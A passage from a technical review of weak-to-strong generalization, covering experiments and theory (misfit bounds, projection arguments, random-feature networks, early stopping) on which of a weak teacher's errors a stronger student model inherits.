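| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. The better student recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling only because that ceiling was much higher.

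### Trying it with open models

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. It excluded four of its 25 datasets because the teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on them. The student beat its teacher on each of the other 21.

Improving on that basic result was much harder. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. It also fitted simple classifiers to Llama's activations, hoping they would pick out whatever the strong model represents most prominently. It tried using the classifiers' predictions directly, training the student on them, and dropping the 10% of labels that differed most from them. All three methods did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

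The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). This does not contradict the earlier result, since Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit in the range of model sizes where EleutherAI estimates its two models fall.

Because results vary so much between datasets, supervisors need some trustworthy labels to check whether a student has generalised as they wanted. This conclusion is more convincing than EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. The failure of a handful of methods is weak evidence for that suggestion, and a student that stays below its ceiling has not yet shown everything it can do when trained on correct labels.

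A teacher may also be good at some skills and bad at others. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained Qwen-1.5 models on eight datasets together, including mathematics, planning and reasoning about time. Each model learned from the next smaller one. Students did about as well as when they learned each skill separately. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the mathematics labels with those of an even weaker teacher, or removed mathematics altogether, performance on the other skills hardly changed. Poor teaching in one skill seems to have little effect on the others, at least when the skills are as different as these.

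Having the student relabel its own data did not help here either. Zhou and colleagues found that a second copy trained on the first student's labels did worse than the first student, which they attribute to overconfidence and a loss of variety in the labels. Selecting labels worked better. They trained a separate model to recognise examples on which teacher and student agreed, used it to filter the teacher's labels, and trained the student again on what remained. With the 0.5B teacher, recovery rose from about 30% to about 50%.

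### Teachers that make different mistakes

A teacher might also contribute knowledge that the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether students gain more from teachers whose mistakes differ from their own. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

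Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are.

Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained the students on 15 of the language datasets, using the confidence loss, and measured gain against the student's accuracy before weak-to-strong training, not against the teacher's. The more similar a teacher and student were beforehand, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85).

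Much of this correlation arises because a student far behind its teacher has more to learn and also makes different mistakes. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The analysis also left out three other teachers because some of their students got worse. Those teachers were less accurate than their students were before training, so the finding applies to teachers that start out ahead. The finding is only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make two models less similar without changing their abilities.

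The student's average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% afterwards, compared with 79.2% for the teacher and 86.3% for the ceiling model. The student therefore recovered about 46% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model, close to what GPT-4 achieved with plain training. Goel and colleagues then sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model had answered them correctly.

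| Teacher | Ceiling model | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% |

The second row is the best evidence for elicitation, because the student answered most of these questions correctly although its teacher got them wrong. The row also measures inherited error directly. The questions have only two answers, so the student repeated the teacher's mistake in the remaining 28% of cases, compared with 44% on the questions it had trained on. In the last row it shared 88% of the teacher's mistakes, but it may have made many of these independently, as the ceiling model did.

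Differences in training data could explain at least some of the third row, which Goel and colleagues take as evidence that the teacher passes on knowledge of its own. The student and the ceiling model trained on different halves of the data, and Goel and colleagues report that changing the half is enough to flip 10–11% of a model's answers. If about half of those flips turn wrong answers into right ones, a second ceiling model trained on the student's half would correct about 5 of every 100 answers. The first got about 14 of every 100 wrong, so different data alone could correct more than a third of its mistakes. Comparing the student with this second model would show how much the teacher adds.

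They also propose a higher ceiling of 89.2%, the accuracy of a student that is right whenever either the teacher or the ceiling model is. To reach it, the student would have to choose correctly between their answers each time they disagree.

If differences between models do drive the gains, the gains may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This fits the convergence of representations that Huh and colleagues describe, though models can also share mistakes for other reasons.

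### Whether the mistakes come from blind spots

Burns and colleagues counted how often students repeat a mistake, and Goel and colleagues sorted mistakes by which models make them. Neither group tested whether the teacher went wrong because it lacked a feature that the student has. A small model may represent the relevant feature and still fail to use it, for instance because it had too few training examples. *Trust Functions* (2026) attributes part of the remaining gap to directions outside the teacher's representation, but it takes that explanation from theoretical work. To test the explanation on real models, researchers would have to predict the student's features from the teacher's activations and check whether the repeated mistakes cluster where the prediction fails.

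Burns and colleagues ran the closest test, a small experiment reported in an appendix. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations on science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. The teacher could use only the first k activations, while the student could use them all, so the teacher had a built-in blind spot. The student hardly improved on its teacher, but it did far better when they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones.

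The teacher's blind spot hurt the student because it produced errors that were easy to copy. The teacher's answers depended only on numbers that the student also had, so the student could match them by ignoring everything else. This setting is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning in one respect, because a linear classifier trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge of the task to draw on. Burns and colleagues also withheld an arbitrary part of the list of numbers from the teacher, rather than a meaningful feature.

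A last variation added random mistakes to the labels of a teacher restricted to the first 300 numbers. The student reached roughly the accuracy the teacher had without the added noise, and no higher. It had filtered out the random errors but inherited those caused by the missing numbers.

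## A linear student: which of the teacher's errors it inherits

A linear student keeps its features fixed and learns only how much weight to give each one, as when developers train just the last layer of a pretrained network. The experiment just described used a linear student. Such a student leaves out much of what happens when a language model learns from weak labels, but it is simple enough for us to calculate which of the teacher's errors it inherits. The calculation shows why one blind spot can harm a student much more than another of the same size.

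### Inherited and filtered error

Suppose the task is to predict a number for each photograph x, such as the size of the bird in it. Let f(x) be the correct answer, g(x) the teacher's label and e = g − f the teacher's error. For any function h, let ‖h‖² be the average of h(x)² over all photographs, so the teacher's mean squared error is ‖e‖².

Suppose also that the student's features u₁, u₂ and so on are orthonormal, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. If the student minimises squared error on plenty of weak labels, it gives feature uᵢ a weight equal to the average of g(x)uᵢ(x), so a feature uncorrelated with the labels gets no weight. The trained student is the projection of the labels onto its features, written Pg, which is the combination of those features closest to the labels. The remainder, Qg = g − Pg, is orthogonal to all the student's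 features, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖g‖² = ‖Pg‖² + ‖Qg‖². The same split works for f and e.

If the student can represent the correct answers exactly, then Pf = f, and

student = Pg = Pf + Pe = f + Pe

teacher's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = ‖Pe‖²

The student reproduces Pe, the inherited error, and drops Qe, the filtered error. Its gain over the teacher is exactly ‖Qe‖².

If the student cannot represent the correct answers exactly, it has an error of ‖Qf‖² even when trained on correct labels, and this is the strong ceiling. When trained on weak labels, its error is ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖², and its gain over the teacher is ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖². So it beats the teacher only if it removes more of the teacher's error than its own limitations add.

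This fits the earlier experiment, in which the student filtered out random mistakes but inherited those caused by the teacher's missing numbers. Random mistakes spread over many directions. If an error spreads evenly over 1,000 orthogonal directions and the student can represent 10 of them, the student inherits 1% of the error.

### A blind spot that the student inherits whole

Each photograph has three measurements: the bird's bill length u₁, its wing length u₂, and the background's brightness u₃. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume they are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is the bird's overall size, u₁ + u₂.

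The teacher has features for bill length and brightness but not for wing length, and its labels are u₁ + 0.5u₃. Its error is −u₂ + 0.5u₃, with a mean square of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

The student has features for bill length and wing length but not for brightness. It gives bill length a weight of 1, because the labels rise one for one with it, and wing length a weight of 0, because the labels are unrelated to it. The student's output is therefore u₁, which removes the teacher's brightness error but keeps all the error from its blind spot, wing length. The student's error is 1, and training on correct labels would have reduced it to 0. With errors in place of accuracies, the PGR is (1.25 − 1) / (1.25 − 0) = 0.2.

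The student can measure wing length perfectly, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so, because the weak labels contain no information about wing length. More of these labels would only bring the student's weight on wing length closer to zero. The student in the earlier example, which learned to name striped birds, did better because its teacher's faint cues correlated with the stripes.

### A blind spot that the student partly fills

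Suppose the student has a single feature, overall size (u₁ + u₂), and the teacher's labels are u₁. The teacher's error is then −u₂, with a mean square of 1. The student fits the labels with c(u₁ + u₂), and the mean squared difference, (1 − c)² + c², is smallest at c = ½. Its output is therefore (u₁ + u₂)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The ceiling's error is again 0, so the PGR is 0.5.

This student cannot respond to bill length without responding equally to wing length, so it gives both the same weight even though the labels contain no information about wings. Its answers are always exactly half the correct ones. If the task were only to say whether a bird is larger or smaller than average, the student would be right every time, compared with 75% for its teacher, and its PGR would be 1. A single correct label would also be enough to correct the scale of its answers.

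The two examples differ in the teacher's labels as well as the student's features. The table separates the two.

| Teacher's labels | Teacher's error | Student with bill and wing length | Student with overall size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 1 (PGR 0) | 0.5 (PGR 0.5) |
| u₁ + 0.5u₃ | 1.25 | 1 (PGR 0.2) | 0.5 (PGR 0.6) |

The two students have the same teacher, the same ceiling and the same reconstruction residual, but one inherits the teacher's whole blind spot and the other fills much of it. A decoder working from the teacher's features can recover bill length perfectly but, however powerful it is, can't do better than guessing the average for wing length. It therefore explains half the variance of each student's features.

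Whether the student inherits the teacher's error depends on whether its features tie the part the teacher misses to something the teacher can express. This makes the elicitation hypothesis concrete. Pretraining has already combined bill and wing length into a single size feature, and the labels only have to identify that feature. More features are not always an advantage, since the student that represents bill and wing length separately is more flexible but does worse.

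### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Calculating the filtered error doesn't require knowing the correct answers if the student can represent them. In that case Qf is zero, so the difference between the teacher's labels and the student's outputs is Qg = Qe, and the student's gain equals its mean squared disagreement with the teacher. In the two examples, the disagreements are 0.5u₃ and (u₁ − u₂)/2, and their mean squares, 0.25 and 0.5, match the gains.

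Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit and prove a more general result. The student may choose from any convex set of functions, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. If the set includes f and the student s is the member closest to the labels, then

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖g − f‖² − ‖g − s‖²

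So the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. If the student moves a small step from s towards f, it stays in the set, and because s is already the closest point in the set to g, the step can't bring it closer to g. The angle at s between the directions to f and g must therefore be at least 90 degrees, which means the squared distance from f to g is at least the sum of the squared distances from s to f and from s to g. For a linear student, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit.

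Charikar and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with a weak representation from a 2-layer network and a strong one from an 8-layer network. Across 100 tasks, the gain was close to the misfit. They also trained MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on a database of molecules, to predict properties such as solubility, using labels from much smaller networks. The gain was again close to the misfit. In the artificial tasks, adding a nonlinear function after the last layer made little difference, even though it breaks the convexity assumption.

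Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. Because realistic sets of classifiers are often not convex, it analyses weighted averages of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both convexity and the assumption that the student can represent the target. Its result has a leftover term, which disappears if the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student.

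Misfit has two weaknesses as a practical guide. First, it contains no information about the inherited error. The bill-and-wing student's misfit of 0.25 accurately measures its gain but doesn't reflect its remaining error of 1. Second, misfit can measure a loss instead of a gain. If the teacher is perfect and the student can't represent the correct answers, the two disagree only where the student is wrong. Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal by swapping the two networks. It also appeared without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, because the nominally strong 8-layer network then learned a worse representation than the 2-layer one.

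They also suggest choosing among students with different teachers by taking the one with the smallest difference between the teacher's error and the misfit. This rule picked the best of eight students on two of the three molecule datasets. On the third, it picked one with an error of 5.0 when the best had 3.8. For several students the rule predicted a negative squared error, which is impossible, so the terms it neglects are not always small. The rule also requires correct labels to measure the teacher's error, and those labels could be used to test the students directly.

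### Predicting the inherited error from two representations

The misfit becomes available only after training a student. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead work out what a student will inherit from the two models' representations. Let y be the list of correct answers for the n examples that the student trains on. A matrix P_w keeps the part of such a list that the weak model's main features can produce, and P_s does the same for the strong model. So I − P_w keeps what the weak model is unable to learn, and P_s(I − P_w) keeps the part of this that the strong model could have learned. Under fairly general conditions on the representations, Xue and colleagues proved that

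mean squared gap between student and strong ceiling ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

where ‖·‖² is now the ordinary sum of squares. P_w and P_s are not quite projections, because regularisation, a penalty on large weights, shrinks each direction a little. It shrinks weak directions most.

In the bird examples, wing length, u₂, is the part of the answer that the teacher cannot learn. The student with separate features can represent all of it, so its gap is 1. Projecting u₂ onto overall size gives (u₁ + u₂)/2, so the other student's gap is 0.5. Both gaps match the errors above.

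The formula applies to a teacher trained on correct answers, whose mistakes therefore come mainly from what it can't represent. Xue and colleagues give an example in which the strong model has a feature equal to the answer y, while the weak model has a noisy version, √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is random noise. Both models also have many features that are pure noise. The teacher's best possible output is about 0.6y + 0.49z, which has an error of 0.4. The student filters out z and outputs 0.6y on new examples, so like the student with the size feature, it gets the direction right but the scale wrong. Its error is 0.16.

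In this case the student also matches the weak labels on its training examples almost perfectly, including the mistakes. It does so through the pure-noise features, which have almost no effect on new examples. So a student can filter out its teacher's mistakes even if it is complex enough to memorise them, and the misfit has to be measured on new examples.

The formula still contains the correct answers y. To avoid needing each one, Xue and colleagues use the greatest length that P_s(I − P_w)v can have for any vector v of length 1. The square of this length, multiplied by the average squared answer, is an upper limit on the gap. For the bird examples, the limits are 2 and 1, twice the real gaps of 1 and 0.5, so they still rank the two students correctly.

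They then tested whether the number predicts results for real models, fixing the strong model in each experiment and varying the teacher.

| Strong model | Teachers | Tasks | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three datasets of molecular properties | Last layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers | 22 other models of this kind | Two sets of moral judgements | Last layer |
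| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

The number correlated strongly with the student's error in all three experiments. This is most surprising for Qwen-7B, because the theory assumes fixed features and Qwen-7B's features changed when the whole model was trained. Xue and colleagues used the activations from before this training as a rough substitute for fixed features. The number also correlated with the student's error better than model size did. Among the smaller language models, the size of a teacher's representation correlated poorly with its student's error, and some of the smallest molecule models were better teachers than larger ones, probably because they had trained for longer.

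### A ceiling that more weak labels do not raise

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, arrive at the same overlap by studying how linear models learn step by step. Let Π_T and Π_S be the projections onto everything that the teacher and the student can represent, and let w* be the correct answer. The part of w* that the teacher can't represent is Π_T^⊥w*. Wu and colleagues proved that even if the teacher learns perfectly from correct labels and the student learns perfectly from the teacher, the student's risk exceeds that of the strong ceiling by

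½‖Π_SΠ_T^⊥w*‖²

The ½ appears because risk here is half the mean squared error. The excess is zero only if the student cannot represent any of what the teacher misses in the correct answer. In the bird examples, the excess is 0.5 and 0.25, which is half of 1 and 0.5.

Real training is never perfect, so they also derived an upper bound on the student's excess error from limited data. It has three components:

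| Component | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Propagated teacher error | Noise in the teacher's weights, because it had limited correct labels | More correct labels for the teacher; filtering by the student |
| Student optimisation error | The student's imperfect fit to the weak labels | More weak labels |
| Irreducible alignment bias | Mainly what the teacher cannot represent and the student has learned to represent | Neither kind of label |

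The alignment bias is irreducible for a given teacher and student, but changing either one can reduce it. A teacher with a feature for wing length would remove it, and a student that bundles wings with bills would halve it. If this bias is causing a student to level off below its ceiling, a developer will gain nothing by generating more weak labels.

The propagated error may also explain why students can get worse when they train for too long, as Burns and colleagues found with language models. A linear student first learns the directions in which its features vary most, then gradually learns the others. It inherits all of the teacher's noise in the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction in the rest. If the task depends on only a few high-variance directions, the student does best when training stops once it has learned them. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the student's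 error was lowest partway through training.

Their main guarantee is that a student with enough weak labels will outperform its teacher. They also prove that with careful stopping, the PGR approaches 1 as the teacher gets more correct labels. But the proof assumes that both models can represent the task completely, and the student gains only by filtering out noise, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a teacher with a blind spot.

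### Equally accurate teachers, different students

A teacher's accuracy measures the inherited and filtered parts of its error together, but only the inherited part affects the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* works out how badly this can mislead someone choosing a teacher.

In one of its examples, the teacher's average squared error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in an orthogonal direction. The student has a single feature, which can't fully represent the target, so its error would be 2 even if it were trained on correct labels. Training on the teacher's labels adds only the part of the teacher's error that lies along that feature. If that part is 1, the student's error is 3, which is lower than the teacher's, but if it is 4, the student's error rises to 6.

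So the less accurate teacher can be the better choice. Suppose a student can represent the correct answers, and that one teacher has an error of 1, all of which the student can represent, while another has an error of 4, none of which it can. The student will have an error of 1 after learning from the first teacher and none after learning from the second. *Accuracy Is Not Value* considers a student that learns from a weighted average of several teachers' labels. It proves that the weights that make the labels most accurate can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weights, relative to the error it could have avoided.

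The experiments in the paper are all synthetic, so it is unclear how often this matters in practice. In one, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in a few.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Developers usually have plenty of unlabelled examples, on which they can run any number of teachers and train any number of students. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that this is not always enough to choose between two teachers. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips, each equal to 1 or −1, and let the student have features for u and z but not for v. The teachers' labels are

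g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The student's output is 2u + z if it learns from the first teacher and −2u + z if it learns from the second. The correct answer is either 0.5u + v or the exact opposite, −0.5u − v. The inputs, the labels and the trained students are identical in both cases, but the errors are not:

| Correct answer | Teacher 1 | Its student | Teacher 2 | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
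| 0.5u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −0.5u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

In the first row, training a student makes things worse with teacher 1 and better with teacher 2, and in the second row the effects are reversed. The misfit is 1 for both teachers in both rows, so we can't use it to predict which teacher's student will improve. The best mixture of labels is five parts teacher 1 to three parts teacher 2 in the first row, and three parts to five in the second. We can't work out which row we are in from any amount of unlabelled data, but we could from a single label known to be correct.

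Comparing the teachers doesn't solve the problem either. The difference between two teachers' labels is the difference between their errors, so an error they share cancels out. Suppose two teachers both lack a feature for wing length, and their labels are u₁ + 0.5u₃ and u₁ − 0.5u₃. The labels differ only in their dependence on the brightness of the background, so comparing them doesn't reveal that both leave out wing length. Averaging the labels removes the brightness term and reduces the error from 1.25 to 1. But the student with features for bill and wing length filters out brightness anyway, so its error is 1 with either teacher or with the average.

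Xue and colleagues could predict students' errors without correct labels because they knew how the teachers had learned, which the two-row example leaves open. If a teacher is the best fit to the correct answers with known features, we can recover from its labels everything about those answers that its features can express. Only the part that no teacher can represent stays hidden. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that we can then calculate every student's gain without correct labels if and only if no student's output extends into this hidden part.

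The bird examples show what this condition rules out. Suppose we know that the teacher's label u₁ is the best fit it can produce. The student with separate features also outputs u₁, so its gain is zero whatever role wing length plays in the correct answer. The student with the size feature outputs (u₁ + u₂)/2, which extends into the hidden part. The teacher's error is 1, while this student's error is 0.5 if the correct answer is u₁ + u₂ and 2.5 if it is u₁ − u₂. Neither the weak labels nor the unlabelled examples can distinguish these cases, so a student that fills its teacher's blind spot depends on its pretraining having combined properties in the right way.

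Xue and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming the worst about the hidden part when they calculate their number. The number would be the same for a task that depends only on bill length, where the blind spot does no harm. Its success suggests that in ordinary tasks, teachers with larger blind spots relative to the student also tend to miss more of the answer. This makes the number useful for screening many teachers of very different quality, but it would be a poor reason to trust one particular student on a question that nobody can check.

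To choose the best mixture of m teachers, we need to estimate at most m − 1 numbers about the correct answers, even if the student has thousands of features. A small set of correct labels can therefore help more than any number of weak ones, although a random sample may miss rare cases.

### What a linear student leaves out

The split into inherited and filtered error holds only for students that fit the labels by pure projection. Many linear learners also shrink their outputs through regularisation or early stopping, so the teacher's errors can cancel the student's. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives the example of a student that always outputs half of its label. If the correct answer is 1, training on correct labels gives 0.5, while training on a wrong label of 2 gives 1. A student trained on the teacher's labels can therefore outperform the strong ceiling, giving a PGR above 1.

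The confidence loss that worked well for Burns and colleagues is not linear either, because its target depends on the student's own answer. We would expect it to help a student whose answers have the right sign but are too small, like the one with the size feature, because pushing hesitant answers towards certainty would correct their scale. It would not help a student that gives wing length no weight.

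Classification allows another kind of correction, which Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) analyse in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* without assuming linearity. Suppose a teacher mislabels one film review but correctly labels nine paraphrases of it, and the student gives nearly all paraphrases the same answer. Copying the mistake would then contradict nine labels instead of one, so the student corrects the teacher by fitting the labels as well as it can. Lang and colleagues prove error bounds for this situation, which require mislabelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The bounds also cover inputs that the teacher leaves unlabelled.

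Their account agrees with the linear one on the main point, that a student corrects the mistakes it can't easily reproduce. In one of their examples, the teacher labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one that uses a pretrained representation of whole sentences improves on it. A blind spot would be harder to correct if it made the teacher mislabel a review and all its paraphrases, because none of those paraphrases would have a correct label to offset the mistake.

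The most important thing the linear model leaves out is change in the student's features during fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both defend the assumption of fixed features with earlier evidence that fine-tuning a large language model is approximately like training a linear model on fixed features, and the results for Qwen-7B lend it some support. But when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on weak labels, the correct answers became easier to read from its activations, which could not happen if the features had stayed the same.

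## Two-layer networks: how far the student can get past its teacher

A two-layer network computes features in its first layer and takes a weighted sum of them in its second. If the first layer stays fixed, the student is still linear in those features. The teacher can then be the same kind of network with fewer features, which lets us calculate how far the student can surpass it. If the first layer is also trained, the student can learn features it did not start with, as a fine-tuned language model can.

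### A teacher with fewer random features

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied networks with a random first layer. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the output is

f(x) = (1/√m) × [w₁σ(u₁·x) + w₂σ(u₂·x) + … + w_mσ(u_m·x)]

Each uᵢ is a fixed random direction, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The teacher has a small number m of units, and the student has many more. The teacher learns from unlimited correct answers, so its errors come only from having too few units to represent the right function. The student starts with all its weights at zero and learns from unlimited weak labels.

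A student with enough units can represent everything the teacher computes, including its mistakes. Projecting the teacher's function onto the student's features therefore removes nothing, and a student trained to convergence copies its teacher. The student can outperform the teacher only if training stops early.

### Why early stopping filters the teacher's error

The student learns some patterns in the labels much faster than others. With unlimited units, its output after training for a time t is

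(1 − e^(−ψ₁t)) c₁e₁ + (1 − e^(−ψ₂t)) c₂e₂ + …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are orthonormal patterns, cᵢ is the amount of pattern eᵢ in the teacher's labels, and ψᵢ is how fast the student learns it. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the student learns simple trends quickly and intricate patterns slowly.

Suppose the correct answer is e₁, which has a mean square of 1, and the teacher's error is 0.1. Because the teacher is the best fit its units allow, the mean square of its labels and the coefficient of e₁ in them are both 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The e₁ part contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to that mean square, and patterns unrelated to the correct answer contribute the other 0.09. The teacher's error is therefore 0.1² = 0.01 from the missing part of e₁ plus 0.09 from the unrelated patterns. Suppose also that the student learns e₁ at speed 1 and the unrelated patterns at speed 0.01.

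| Training time | Share of the teacher's e₁ learned | Share of the irrelevant patterns learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.186 |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

At time 10, the student's error is about a ninth of its teacher's. It has learned the useful pattern and hardly any of the others. But its output is close to 0.9e₁ instead of e₁, and no stopping time can correct this. The shortfall leaves an error of 0.1² = 0.01, the square of the teacher's error.

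### The quadratic limit

Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student in this setting can't do much better. If the correct answers have a mean square of 1, the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's. With a teacher error of 0.1, the student's error is therefore at least 0.0075. A poor teacher leaves much less room for improvement. If its error is 0.9, slightly better than always answering zero, the student's error is at least 0.6.

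A rough version of the argument uses only the lengths of the functions, where a function's length is the square root of its mean square. The correct answer has length 1, and a teacher with an error of 0.1 has length √0.9, or about 0.949. Training from zero multiplies each pattern in the labels by a factor between 0 and 1, so the student's output can't be longer than the teacher's. The student is therefore at least 0.051 from the correct answer, and its error, the square of that distance, is at least 0.0026. The full proof raises this minimum to 0.0075.

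The same reasoning applies to a chain of students, because each one can only shrink the output of the one before. In this setting, bootstrapping through intermediate models, which helped in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, can't overcome the limit. Medvedev and colleagues show that the limit also holds for any feature spaces and a broad class of learning rules, even if pretraining has made the student's features more informative.

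However, the limit depends on where the student's second layer starts. If pretraining has set those weights close to the right values, the student can begin with an error below the limit, whatever its teacher. The limit also concerns squared error. An output of 0.9e₁, like the answers of the student with the size feature, has some squared error because it is too small, but its sign is always right.

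### When the student reaches the limit

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out when early stopping achieves the quadratic gain. They classify patterns by degree. A pattern of degree 1 is a weighted sum of the inputs, one of degree 2 involves products of two inputs, and so on. With d inputs, a teacher with d^α units can learn patterns of degree below α. If the target is a single pattern of degree k, where k is less than α, the teacher's error is about d^(k−α), and a student stopped at the right time has an error of about the square of that. With 100 inputs, a degree-2 target and a teacher with a million (100³) units, the errors are about 0.01 for the teacher and 0.0001 for the student, ignoring constants.

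The student has to stop after learning the target and before learning the patterns that contain most of the teacher's error, which lie near the limit of the teacher's capacity. For a degree-2 target and a teacher with d⁷ units, the outcomes are as follows. (ReLU networks of this kind have no patterns of odd degree above 1.)

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Student's error | Compared with the teacher's error of d⁻⁵ |
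|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | Much worse |
| 2 or 4 | d⁻¹⁰ | The square |
| 6 | d⁻⁷ | Better, but not the square |
| 8 | d⁻⁵ | No real gain |

The window is wide here because the teacher has far more capacity than the task needs. But the window's position depends on the degree of the correct answer, and a developer without correct labels would have to guess that degree.

If even a small part of the target has a degree above the teacher's capacity, no stopping time gives the student a substantial gain. Suppose that with 100 inputs and a million-unit teacher, 99% of the target's mean square has degree 2 and 1% has degree 4. The teacher misses nearly all of the degree-4 part, which adds about 0.01 to its error. Its error on the degree-2 part is of similar size. Early stopping removes most of the degree-2 error but leaves the 0.01, so the student's error falls by a constant factor at most. Oliveira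 and Paquette conclude that a student can't recover what its teacher could not represent, which is a blind spot in the sense used throughout this report.

If the teacher has enough capacity for the whole target, the student can always improve on it, though perhaps not quadratically. In another example, the target again combines degrees 2 and 4. By the time the student has learned the small degree-4 part, it has also begun to copy the teacher's errors about the large degree-2 part. The lowest error the student can reach is then the teacher's error to the power 5/3.

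These results depend on formulas that replace the random networks with their average behaviour, and on the assumption that real networks follow those formulas. Simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs matched the formulas closely. The student is also infinitely wide, although the authors expect the same results for a finite student that is wide enough.

### Errors caused by limited data

The teachers so far were trained on unlimited correct labels but had too few features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which both models have nearly all the features they need but the teacher learned from a small number of noisy labels.

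Their example is naming the make of a car from a photograph. The student uses the logo, which is simple, and the teacher uses the car's overall design, which is complex. Because the teacher was trained on few labelled cars, it gets some details of how design relates to make wrong. These mistakes depend on the design and are almost unrelated to the logo, so they affect the student like independent noise, which averages out as the student is trained on more cars.

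Let d_w and d_s be the number of independent features that the teacher and student use, k the number they share, and N the number of weak labels. If the features follow a normal distribution, the fraction of the teacher's noise error that the student inherits is

[k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / d_w

The student inherits all of the noise in the shared features, however many weak labels it gets, but only a fraction d_s/N of the noise in the others. The table uses the sizes from one of the simulations, with 200 features for the teacher and 100 for the student.

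| Shared features | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels | Unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6% | 5% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45% |

In the simulations with 90 shared features, the student beat its teacher but did worse than a strong model trained directly on the teacher's few correct labels. When Dong and colleagues reduced the label noise until it was no larger than the errors from missing features, the student sometimes failed to beat the teacher. They also used five ResNet image networks to teach another network, CLIP, to estimate people's ages from photographs. There too, the student recovered a larger share of the gap when there was less overlap, consistent with the correlation Goel and colleagues found in language models.

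This is consistent with the bird examples, where the inherited error came from wing length, a feature that only the student had. The noise here is in features that only the teacher has.

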